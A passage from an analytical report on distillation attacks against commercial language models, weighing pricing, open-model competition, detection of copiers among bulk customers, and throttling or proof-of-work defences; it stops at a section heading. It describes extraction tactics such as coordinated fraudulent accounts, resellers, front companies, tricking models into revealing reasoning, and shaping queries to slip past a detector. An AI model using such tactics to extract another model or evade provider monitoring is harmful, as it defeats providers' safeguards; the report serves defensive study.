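A company that can train a model with 975 billion parameters could easily afford any of these sums. An open teacher is also not always cheaper for a developer willing to break the rules. Fable 5.2 would cost $16,000 from a reseller charging a tenth of the list price. That is about the same as DeepSeek V4-Pro at peak hours and far less than Kimi K3, but well above the two DeepSeek models on OpenRouter.

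The main advantages of an open teacher are that the developer knows which model wrote the answers, can't lose its accounts, and can read the model's full reasoning. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on, and that copiers have to trick closed models into outputting it. A developer that runs the open model on its own machines pays for chips and electricity instead of tokens.

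### DeepSeek's price cut and its reversal

The cheapest open models cost a small fraction of what the best closed ones do. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 57-fold difference, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026).

The $0.87 price didn't last. DeepSeek had launched V4-Pro in April at up to $3.48 per million tokens, then offered a 75% discount. *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* (Engadget, 2026) reports that the company made the discount permanent in May. This set off a price war in China, but *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that by the end of June DeepSeek was planning to charge $1.77 at peak hours. From August 16, V4-Pro's output cost $3.96 at peak hours and half as much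 at other times, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). The permanent discount had lasted less than three months, and the new peak price was higher than the launch price.

DeepSeek (2026) announced the increase along with an upgraded V4-Pro, so customers were paying partly for a better model. They could also keep using the April version, which other companies can host because its weights are public. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026) lists that version at $1.51 per million output tokens on OpenRouter on December 4. A developer that has published a model's weights can raise its own price, but it can't make other hosts raise theirs.

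Some American companies have moved work to open models to save money. Gordon reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by steering employees towards Kimi and GLM, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for its simpler coding tasks. In one week of July, Chinese models supplied 57% of the tokens that U.S. firms used on OpenRouter. That share overstates the loss to American providers, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around and Chinese models bring in much less money per token than American ones.

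It's less clear that this competition has lowered the price of the best closed models. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Google had repeatedly cut Gemini prices to compete with open models, but Tunguz found the same month that Google had been raising them steeply. The largest cuts this year were to smaller models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. Fable's price has fallen by only a fifth since June and is still ten times DeepSeek's peak price. Open models seem to limit prices mostly for work they can already do well.

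For work that open-weight models can do well, a closed-model provider can't raise its price enough to deter copying, because its customers would leave. But copiers also have little reason to extract those capabilities from a closed model. Providers keep their pricing power for capabilities in which open models are weaker, and these are also the capabilities worth copying.

### How far ahead the closed models are

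The lead depends heavily on the task. The table shows selected scores that Thinking Machines published in July, with Inkling and its teacher for comparison.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 87.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% (Kimi K2.6) | 94.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 51.3% | 63.8% | 82.7% (GLM-5.2) | 89.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
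| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 50.7% | 54.3% | 62.1% (GLM-5.2) | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Expert questions in many fields (HLE, text only) | 29.4% | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM-5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 36.9% | 43.9% | 57.0% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 77.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Open models had nearly caught up on science questions but were 13 to 20 points behind on the last three tests. The comparison doesn't include Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced a day after Inkling. Moonshot's own tests placed K3 among the top three models, and the ranking site Arena.AI briefly ranked it first. Gordon reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hadn't expected a Chinese model to get this close to the frontier for at least another six months.

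People who used K3 placed it somewhat lower. Lambert discussed it in a podcast, *Open models recap*, with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect. Brand rated K3 about level with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for coding, when GPT-5.6 was already out. The two also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new version roughly every six weeks, so a lag of one or two versions would be six weeks to three months. Another Chinese model from that summer, Meituan's LongCat-2.0, matched American releases from February, which suggests a lag of about five months.

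Brand warned against trusting any single estimate of how many months open models trail closed ones, because supporters and critics of open models each pick the tests that suit them. Both closed and open developers have released better models since July, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and the upgraded V4-Pro. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that closed models lead by six weeks to five months in coding, and by longer in factual knowledge and on the hardest problems.

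### What a short lead does to the sums

A copier that can wait for an open model gains only earlier access to the capability. Suppose the capability's $20 million value to the hypothetical copier accrues evenly over two years, or about $833,000 a month. If an open model with the same capability will arrive later and cost nothing to adopt, copying is worth about $833,000 for each month of the delay.

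With a five-month lead, the copier's gain is $4.2 million and the break-even multiplier is 62, compared with 76 before. With a six-week lead, the multiplier is about 14. If the lead were under 16 days, the copier's fixed costs alone would exceed the gain, and copying would lose money at any token price. Open models could therefore make copying unprofitable where pricing can't, but only if they followed the frontier much more closely than they do now.

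These figures are for a company whose models trail the best open ones, whereas Moonshot and Zhipu make those models. Lambert and Brand rank the two as the leading open developers, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen close behind. If Moonshot wants a capability that Kimi lacks, other open models may lack it too, and Moonshot could then be waiting for a model it has to build itself. Open models thus remove the motive to copy for most developers, but much less so for the four, apart from MiniMax, that Anthropic accuses of copying on the largest scale.

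### How much copying contributes

A copier's motive also depends on how much copying improves its model. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation significantly shortens Chinese companies' development and reduces their training costs. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of those companies' strategy. That inference is weak, because a company might collect a lot of cheap data that makes only a modest difference. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) similarly claims that the campaigns let companies mimic frontier capabilities for a fraction of the development time and cost. Anthropic does have experimental evidence, since it found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. But its experiments don't show how much of a finished model came from Claude.

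Lambert thinks copying has a real but shrinking effect. Copied answers mainly help with supervised fine-tuning, which first teaches a model how to reason through a kind of task. Lambert says such a data set usually has about a million prompts with high-quality answers. Most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning, which labs have greatly expanded. Lambert estimates that a lab that copies answers in a field where American models are far ahead gains "a few months on a specific domain".

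The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba could amount to one or two data sets of the usual size, a million prompts, if most of the exchanges were single steps in longer agent sessions. At 100 steps per session, they would make about 1.5 million sessions. Some of the traffic may also have served other purposes.

One such purpose could be grading. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a lab can have Claude or GPT grade its model's attempts. Lambert replies that this would be far too expensive and slow for the millions of attempts involved, and that a lab's own grader might work just as well. But a large company could afford it. If Fable 5 read 20,000 tokens of each attempt and wrote 500 in reply, grading 30 million attempts would cost about $6.8 million at its June list price, or $0.7 million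 through a reseller. Lambert's points about speed and quality are better reasons to doubt that labs do this routinely.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, also thinks people overrate distillation. Millidge points out that DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any example answers. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it worked. Millidge adds that American labs get examples by paying human experts, and that Chinese labs could do the same if they lost access to Claude. Zyphra itself prefers to distill from other models because it's much cheaper.

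If Chinese labs could replace Claude with human experts, losing access wouldn't stop them, but copying could still save them a lot of money. At an assumed $50 per worked solution, a million solutions from experts would cost $50 million, while the hypothetical copier pays $60,000 for a million usable answers.

The Interconnected blogger visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and found that they had few good suppliers of such data. One team had tried Chinese data vendors and given up because the quality was poor. The blogger concluded that distillation was a shortcut for independent labs with too little data, and that losing it would be a temporary setback. Labs inside large companies supposedly needed it less because they could use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba, which doesn't fit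 that theory well.

The two sides disagree most directly about Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no impact, because Fable came out only in June and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. Supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, so Moonshot would have had to collect the data and finish a large training run within about six weeks. This makes it unlikely that Fable shaped most of K3's abilities, though Moonshot could have added Fable data late in training to improve one or two areas.

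### Whether labs with less computing can keep up

Epoch AI asked whether anything could make up for a shortage of computing. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Smaller labs could in principle close such a gap by inventing better methods, reproducing other labs' methods or training on other labs' models. Epoch AI doubts that better methods will be enough, because testing them also takes computing and the richer labs have excellent researchers too. Reproducing other labs' methods helps, but the richer labs can also adopt the smaller labs' ideas, and a new training run takes months.

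Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, looked the most promising. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into existing Qwen models, the resulting models did as well on science questions as models trained with several times more computing, and as well on a mathematics test as models trained with orders of magnitude more. Such large savings may not carry over to other skills. For a broader comparison, Epoch AI looked at Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size across several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

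The size of the student model also matters. R1 itself scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing a lab needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. Labs that want only a narrow capability could save more. Savings larger than Epoch AI estimates are one possible explanation for Kimi K3's success three months later, but Lambert and Brand give others, including more smuggled and offshore chips, lower costs in China and fewer customers to serve.

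Lambert's estimate and Epoch AI's lead to different conclusions about whether prices could deter a company like MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research computing in a year. If copying gains MiniMax three months in one field that takes up a tenth of its research, it saves about $3.5 million. Its 13 million exchanges from the February report would have cost between $0.8 million and $3.9 million at list price, so the break-even multiplier is between 1 and 5, ignoring fixed costs. If copying instead lets MiniMax do with $141 million what would otherwise take three times as much, it saves $282 million, and the multiplier is between 72 and 362.

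The second case probably overstates the saving, because it applies a gain in training efficiency to all of a company's research. Even so, the range is very wide. If Lambert is right, list prices are already close to deterring some campaigns, which stay profitable because of resale discounts and cheap subscriptions. No plausible price would deter extraction if Epoch AI is right.

### Whether the strongest model is the best teacher

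Copying a frontier model is worthwhile only if its answers improve a student model more than an open model's answers would. Published research hasn't shown that they do. Lambert says that the best open data set for teaching models to reason still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small open model. Many researchers have tried to improve on this data set with answers from much stronger models, but they have mostly failed. Nobody knows why, though Lambert suspects that the stronger models' answers may not suit the student's earlier training.

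If this holds for large commercial models too, developers would lose little by learning from an open model instead of paying to copy Claude. But MiniMax rushed to switch to a new Claude model, which would make little sense if training on the older one worked just as well. Lambert suspects that Chinese labs have found methods they haven't published. Or the labs may assume, without having checked, that newer models are better.

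### When the open model is itself a copy

An open-weight model that developers use lawfully may itself have been built through unlawful extraction. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Chinese labs extracting capabilities from American models and releasing them in open-weight models, which American developers then legally learn from. Inkling could be an example. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same family as K2.5, on data from GPT-4o. If so, some of OpenAI's work may have reached Thinking Machines through Moonshot, without Thinking Machines breaking OpenAI's terms.

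Suppose ten labs want the same capability and a higher price deters nine of them. If the tenth copies it and publishes the weights, the other nine get most of the benefit without buying a token from the provider. The price therefore has to deter the lab that gains the most from copying, and the average lab's break-even multiplier doesn't matter. Publishing the weights does reduce the copy's value to the lab that made it (its V), because competitors can use the copy too. But Moonshot still charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, so a lab can evidently still sell access to a model after releasing its weights.

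Lambert and Brand offer a partial answer to this objection. If copied answers were enough to reproduce a model, any developer could now match Kimi K3 by training on its output, but they don't expect anyone to do so by supervised fine-tuning alone. Each developer in the chain still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Inkling fits this view, since Kimi's answers made up a small part of its training and it went on to beat Kimi K2.5 on most tests. Later developers do get a head start, and the first lab's extraction makes it nearly free for them.

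New open models could also become scarce. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. Under such restrictions, developers could keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the frontier each month, and A would rise again for companies outside China.

Sequoia Capital proposes that American providers sell the right to train on their models' answers. Approved companies would pay for metered access to models somewhat behind the frontier, and providers could leave out dangerous capabilities. Providers would earn money from developers like Thinking Machines, which currently have a reason to learn from Kimi instead. The plan wouldn't make copying more expensive for Moonshot, which wouldn't qualify for access. Providers would also have to distinguish approved buyers from copiers,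 whose requests can look much the same.

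## Bulk and synthetic-data customers whose traffic resembles copying

A provider that wants to raise prices or set limits only for copiers has to tell them apart from its other heavy users. Many companies have good reasons to send a model millions of similar requests, and some train their own models on the answers. These customers also pay the least per token. A copier who passes for one of them gets the same discounts, and a limit strict enough to stop the copier would also stop the legitimate customers.

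### Who sends millions of similar requests

A data-labeling firm has a model sort or score many items under the same instructions. A company testing its own software may have a model grade tens of thousands of outputs against a fixed rubric, and an insurer may run its whole archive of claims through a single prompt. Coding tools send a model every step their users' agents take. Other customers buy synthetic data, which is training data that a model writes. A bank, for example, could have Claude write a million invented fraud reports and use them to train a small in-house model to spot real ones.

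Providers want this business. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's introduction to Anthropic, describes the company's cheapest tier, Haiku, as a model for high-volume jobs such as routing support requests and writing summaries.

The labs that Anthropic accuses of copying asked for much the same work. In September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu had Claude score and filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests, and that Xiaomi had it judge the quality of answers. A labeling or evaluation firm could send identical requests. In February, Anthropic published a prompt similar to ones the copiers used. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. A company that sells business analytics might attach that instruction to every question its customers ask.

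Some companies both buy access to models and develop their own. Cursor sells a coding tool that can use Claude, and Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026) notes that Cursor built its own Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company in that position could train on the answers it buys for its users without changing its requests.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms bar customers from using the service or its outputs to develop competing models. A bank may generally train a fraud detector on Claude's answers because the detector doesn't compete with Claude, but a rival laboratory may not train a chatbot on the same answers. The two customers differ in what they do with the answers after receiving them, and they do it on machines the provider can't see.

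Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign "to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without authorization". Scale is the only part of this definition directly visible in the traffic, and honest bulk customers also operate at that scale.

A provider can ask new customers about their plans and write the answers into a contract. The contract gives the provider grounds to sue or close an account later, but a copier can lie or use a front company. If Anthropic is right that a shell company was behind MiniMax's resale service, at least one lab has already used a front company.

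### Why the largest customers pay the least per token

Heavy users can combine three kinds of discount. The first is for stored input. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a briefing for investors, reports that Anthropic charged $0.25 per million tokens for rereading stored input on Fable 5.1, a fortieth of the $10 it charged for new input. The second is for requests that can wait, which are half price on GPT-6 Astra. The third is for businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic offers these businesses lower token rates, but Anthropic hasn't published how much lower.

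An agent's exchange of 50,000 input and 2,000 output tokens on Fable 5.1 costs 60 cents without discounts. If 45,000 of the input tokens come from storage, the price falls to 16 cents, ignoring the storage fee. A 50% batch discount would then bring it to 8 cents, 13% of the undiscounted price, before any volume deal.

The discount for stored input favors customers who send the same input repeatedly, and Anthropic lists highly repetitive prompts among the hallmarks of copying. A provider could make copying more expensive by withdrawing the first two discounts, but this might hurt honest customers more than copiers. The agent's exchange would cost over seven times as much. The hypothetical copier reuses little stored input, so its price would roughly double at most, far too small an increase to stop it.

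Volume discounts are harder for copiers to exploit than discounts for stored input and batches. A copier working through throwaway accounts can get the latter from the first day, but a multi-year contract requires an identifiable company with a credit record and a non-refundable financial commitment. A provider can therefore offer its deepest discounts on these contracts with less risk than on open sign-up, though a well-funded front company could still qualify.

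### How much traffic a copier's account carries

Anthropic's reports include enough figures to calculate the average traffic per account for several campaigns. The second row uses the count from Anthropic's June letter to the Senate.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Not known |
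| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 0.77 million to 3 million | 273 | 2,800 to 11,000 | 280 to 1,100 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

Zhipu's range is wide because Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the step that cleaned up Claude's reasoning and over 3 million in all, but didn't say whether all of them came from the 273 accounts. The averages also hide large differences. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each, five times the average for the three labs.

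Most of these accounts would not stand out by volume. The accounts in Moonshot's relay sent fewer requests a day than many people type. Even on the busiest day, Alibaba's accounts averaged about as many requests as one programmer's coding agent makes in nine 100-step sessions.

Providers usually set API rate limits by the minute. Alibaba's average account sent 860 requests a day, or about one every 100 seconds, so it could have stayed under a limit of one request a minute by spacing its requests evenly. No provider could sell a coding agent that had to work under such a limit.

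Businesses send far more. According to Sacra, which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned IPO, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. At 6 to 30 cents per exchange, the range used for the copiers, $100,000 a year buys 900 to 4,600 exchanges a day. So even the smallest of these customers sends at least as many requests a day as Alibaba's average account did on its busiest day. The average customer in this group spends $2.2 million a year, enough for 7 million to 37 million exchanges. MiniMax's February campaign involved 13 million.

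The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. At 30 cents per exchange, that is 20 million exchanges a day per customer, nearly seven times what all of Alibaba's accounts sent at their peak. The conversion is rough because some of the money pays for subscriptions and a large company's traffic comes from many employees. But the gap is too large for any plausible correction to make copiers the heavier users.

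A single honest project can also use more tokens than a copier's account. Sacra reports that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours when Anthropic searched biological data sets for new enzymes. If each exchange used 8,000 to 52,000 tokens, Alibaba's average account used between 7 million and 45 million tokens on its busiest day.

Not every bulk user whose traffic looks suspicious is copying the model. A dating-app studio that bought Claude access through resellers sent about 170,000 messages a day for two weeks. Anthropic writes that the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play product, and that no single exchange showed signs that the studio was deceiving people. In another case, a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

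### Detecting copying from the content of queries

If volume can't separate copiers from customers, the content of their queries might. That is the idea behind the detector that Liu and colleagues tested on batches of 1,500 queries. The detector first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares an incoming batch with a batch of past normal traffic:

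discrepancy = (average similarity within the normal batch) + (average similarity within the incoming batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two batches)

If both batches come from the same mix of users, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. The detector averages this score over 20 normal batches and flags the incoming batch if the average exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing pairs of normal batches and taking the score that 95% of the pairs fell below, so the detector needs no examples of copying.

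Researchers paired 14 sets of extraction queries with normal ones. The extraction queries came from four published attacks and included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template and Wikipedia text. The normal queries came from public data sets, including film reviews, news items and real chatbot conversations about medicine. The detection rate was 59% when extraction queries made up 5% of a batch, 94% when they made up 10%, and 100% when they made up 25% or more.

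The false alarm rate was 0.3%, though a threshold at the 95th percentile would normally flag about 5% of normal batches. The rate was lower because the detector averages over 20 comparisons, which smooths out chance differences, while the threshold comes from single comparisons. With one comparison instead of 20, the detector flagged 5.3% of normal batches.

More importantly, the normal batches in the test came from the same data sets as the normal traffic used to train the detector. A provider's customers are much more varied. Suppose queries in a provider's general traffic have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other, while a labeling firm's queries, which share a long instruction, average 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the general traffic. The discrepancy is then 0.5 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.6. Because the detector measures how unusual a batch is, it would probably flag the firm every time,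 even if the firm were an honest bulk customer.

A detector's error rates can change a lot on new traffic. Liu and colleagues also tested PRADA, an older detector for queries to image classifiers, on text. It had raised almost no false alarms on images, but on text it flagged 52% of the normal users and caught only 49% of the attackers.

A provider could avoid some false alarms by comparing each customer's traffic with its past traffic or with that of similar businesses. But the past traffic might already contain copying. When Liu and colleagues put 5% extraction queries into the pool of normal traffic, the false-alarm rate rose to 63%, and the detector caught almost none of the batches that also contained 5% extraction queries. Anthropic would have to keep extraction queries out of its reference traffic while labs open thousands of accounts.

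The detector also needs many queries. In a test on five of the 14 pairs, where copying made up 5% of traffic, it caught 74% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1% of batches of 100. At Alibaba's peak, an average account would have filled a batch of 1,500 in under two days. A Xiaomi account would have needed nearly four months, and one in Moonshot's relay about nine months. The average account in the February campaigns sent fewer than 750 queries in total.

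So the provider has to pool accounts, but if it pools too many, the copying becomes a small share of the traffic. Anthropic's usage-based sales came to $26.3 billion in nine months, or about $96 million a day. At 6 to 30 cents per exchange, that is 320 million to 1.6 billion exchanges a day. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured made up less than 1% of that traffic even on the campaign's busiest day. The provider therefore has to use other evidence, such as shared payment methods, to group the right accounts before it looks at their queries.

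Copiers can choose queries that look more normal, but this can make the copy less accurate. In one test on film reviews, it lowered detection from 84% to 70% when copying was 5% of the traffic, but the copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. The detector still caught every batch when copying was 10% or more of the traffic. Such a detector can therefore make copying less rewarding even when copiers know how it works.

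### How many honest customers a flag would catch

Copiers are rare among a provider's customers, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than true ones. Suppose that 12 of Anthropic's 11,900 large customers, about one in 1,000, are copying, and that the detector checks one batch from each customer. In the last column, each honest customer is valued at the average of $2.2 million a year.

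| Assumption | Copiers caught | Honest customers flagged | Honest share of flags | Yearly revenue from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published error rates; copiers send only extraction queries | 12 | 36 | 75% | $79 million |
| Published error rates; copying is 5% of each copier's traffic | 7 | 36 | 84% | $79 million |
| The detector flags 5% of honest bulk customers | 12 | 594 | 98% | $1.3 billion |

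The third row is probably closer to what would happen, and could still be optimistic, because bulk customers differ so much from ordinary users and from each other.

Repeated checks would produce more false flags. If errors were random, a provider that tested every customer once a day would flag about 1,000 honest ones within a month at the published error rate. More likely, it would flag the same unusual customers repeatedly. Extending the checks to smaller companies would also add false flags. inter.capital counts over 300,000 business customers, and a 0.3% error rate would flag about 900 of them.

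The detector is still useful, because Anthropic's staff could call 36 customers and ask what they are doing, and most of these companies would have account managers who already know. But automatically limiting or banning every customer it flagged would be a bad idea at any of these error rates.

### Does copying look different?

Anthropic and academic researchers appear to disagree about how easy copiers are to spot. In February, Anthropic said that the volume, structure and focus of the labs' prompts were distinct from normal use. *Caliber* argues that copying spread over many accounts can overlap with heavy legitimate use, both in volume and in what people ask. It adds that providers therefore keep their detectors cautious, which lets some copying through.

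Neither side has published measurements of real traffic. *Caliber* bases its defence on an assumed overlap, and Anthropic hasn't released its records. Anthropic's claim is also based on the campaigns it caught. Copying that looked like ordinary business would be missing from that sample, so the sample can't show that all copying looks different.

The two claims mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. *Caliber* describes an overlap between single accounts, which the traffic figures support, and Anthropic concedes that a single prompt can look harmless. The campaigns were detectable because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, common payment methods and synchronized timing. An honest company has no need to split its work among hundreds of accounts under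 false names.

Copiers can also weaken the evidence from groups of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic could still tell from the coordination that someone was breaking its rules, but not which requests were for training. That is enough to justify a ban, since resale to China breaks the rules whatever the requests are for. Evidence of coordination wouldn't help against a copier that bought access openly through one respectable company.

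Anthropic has run into the same problem with biology. It writes in its September report that a filter can't reliably identify a researcher's intent in technical work with both good and harmful uses, and that safe access requires information about the account and its institution. The same reasoning applies to synthetic data.

### Watching for enterprise-scale throughput

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that AI companies monitor "enterprise-scale throughput patterns". Throughput on that scale is suspicious in a personal or day-old account, but providers want it from business accounts, since usage-based sales make up 79% of Anthropic's revenue. The signal also misses copiers who spread their traffic thinly, as the agencies say Chinese companies deliberately do, and it would catch few of the accounts in the table above. It becomes useful once a provider has linked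 accounts and finds that several hundred apparent individuals together use as much as a large company.

Intermediaries make copying harder to distinguish from legitimate bulk use. According to the advisory, some labs go through cloud platforms and through aggregators that automatically hide data about their users. To the provider, an aggregator looks like one large business with a legitimate reason for high throughput. Throttling it would harm every developer who uses it, but leaving it alone lets the copier continue. The agencies recommend that providers, cloud platforms and aggregators share information, which would help because the aggregator can see which user sent each request.

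They also advise providers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect copying. *Caliber* similarly argues for degrading a flagged account's answers instead of closing the account. Because a customer flagged by mistake would lose some accuracy but keep its access, the paper argues, the provider can risk flagging more accounts.

That may hold for casual users, but it's doubtful for bulk customers. Suppose a labeling firm normally gets 90% of its labels right, and the provider reduces that by a tenth, to 81%. The firm's errors nearly double, and it may sell those labels or train on them before anyone notices. A firm that loses its access at least knows to complain or switch providers. Degraded answers work against copiers because they are hard to notice, but this also makes them worse than a cutoff when the provider mistakes an honest customer for a copier.

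### What throttling would cost

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26 and amended it a week later. Published accounts of both versions allow a rough estimate of what throttling bulk customers would cost.

A uniform limit is not viable. If Anthropic limited every customer to 860 exchanges a day, the average for Alibaba's accounts at their peak, each could spend at most about $94,000 a year at 30 cents per exchange. The 11,900 large customers now spend $26.1 billion a year, 74% of the total. Under the limit, they could spend at most $1.1 billion combined unless they opened more accounts, as copiers already do.

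Throttling only flagged customers would cost far less. If Anthropic halved the use of the 36 honest customers in the example for a month while it investigated, it would lose about $3 million in sales. With 594 customers, it would lose $54 million. Most of that would be lost profit, at least while Anthropic has spare computing capacity. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.28 billion in revenue, so serving cost about 15 cents per dollar of sales.

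Throttling a customer costs a provider less when computing is scarce, because the provider can use the freed capacity for someone else. Anthropic was short of computing in the third quarter, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the quarter's loss to extra capacity bought at short notice. According to Sacra, about $2 billion of charges for matching donations also contributed. Still, a company buying expensive capacity in a hurry gives up little profit when it slows some customers down.

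Losing customers for good would cost Anthropic more than a month of throttling. If a quarter of the flagged honest customers left, Anthropic would lose $20 million a year in the first case and $330 million in the third. They could leave quickly, since many contracts let customers cut their use or end the agreement with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future spending, less than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

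How many would leave is uncertain. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that Claude Code is so deeply embedded in companies' software pipelines and compliance procedures that swapping the model doesn't dislodge it. Sacra observes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them, which makes it easy to leave gradually. It cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing in its market. Spellbook moved because of competition rather than limits, but its example shows that a business built on Claude can switch.

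Some customers were already looking for reasons to spend less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A customer that already doubts its bill may leave before an investigation of its traffic ends.

Throttling one of the five largest customers would be the worst mistake, since losing one would cost about 5% of revenue. Their share of revenue fell to 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them. But each still brings in so much that Anthropic would surely talk to it before limiting its use. A copier hidden among such a customer's users would therefore be the safest from throttling.

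Anthropic also earns a little money from copiers. At list price, all the campaigns it has counted this year would have cost between $12 million and $62 million, less than 0.2% of its revenue for the first nine months. The real figure is probably lower, given cheap subscriptions and stolen cards. An average top-five customer brought in at least 27 times as much as all those campaigns would have at list price, so the risk of losing honest customers is a much stronger reason for Anthropic to hold back than the copiers' payments are.

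Anthropic earned more from rule-breakers as a whole than from the copying campaigns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) takes that estimate from the amended prospectus, and it covers every breach of Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, 5% to 7% is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The copying campaigns account for less than 4% of that amount, even at the highest estimate of their cost. Anthropic didn't break down the rest, but it probably includes unauthorized resale, because resellers also sell Claude to ordinary customers.

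Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, without saying by how much. Closing resellers' accounts would cut off labs that copy Claude through them, but it would also end sales to students and programmers who only want to use it. Those sales could well be worth more than sales to the copiers, so a provider that closes the accounts gives up real revenue to stop a small part of the traffic.

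## Calibrated proof of work: a cost that falls mainly on copiers

A provider that can't be sure who is copying its model could still require gradually more computation from a customer as their queries look more suspicious. In the clearest proposal of this kind, by Dziedzic and colleagues in 2022, customers solve puzzles that get harder as their queries reveal more about the model. The list price stays the same for everyone, and the answers stay accurate.

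### An idea from the fight against spam

Proof of work is a puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to solve one for each email. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly bother an ordinary sender, but it would be impractical for anyone sending millions.

In 2004, Laurie and Clayton calculated in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* that requiring the same puzzle for every email would fail. Because spammers can use hijacked computers, reducing spam to about 1% of email would require a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes. Each computer could then send only 250 emails a day. The average computer sent only about 60, but records from a British internet provider showed that the limit would also stop many honest people who sent a lot of email. Three years later, Liu proposed in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* giving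 easy puzzles to senders with a good record and hard ones to newcomers and known spammers.

Some websites already use uniform puzzles. Ryabitsev, an administrator of the Linux site kernel.org, announced them as a defence against AI companies' crawlers and regretted the need for them. A tiny puzzle can matter there because the pages are otherwise free, but it would matter less to a copier who already pays several cents per answer through a commercial API.

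### How the provider sets the difficulty

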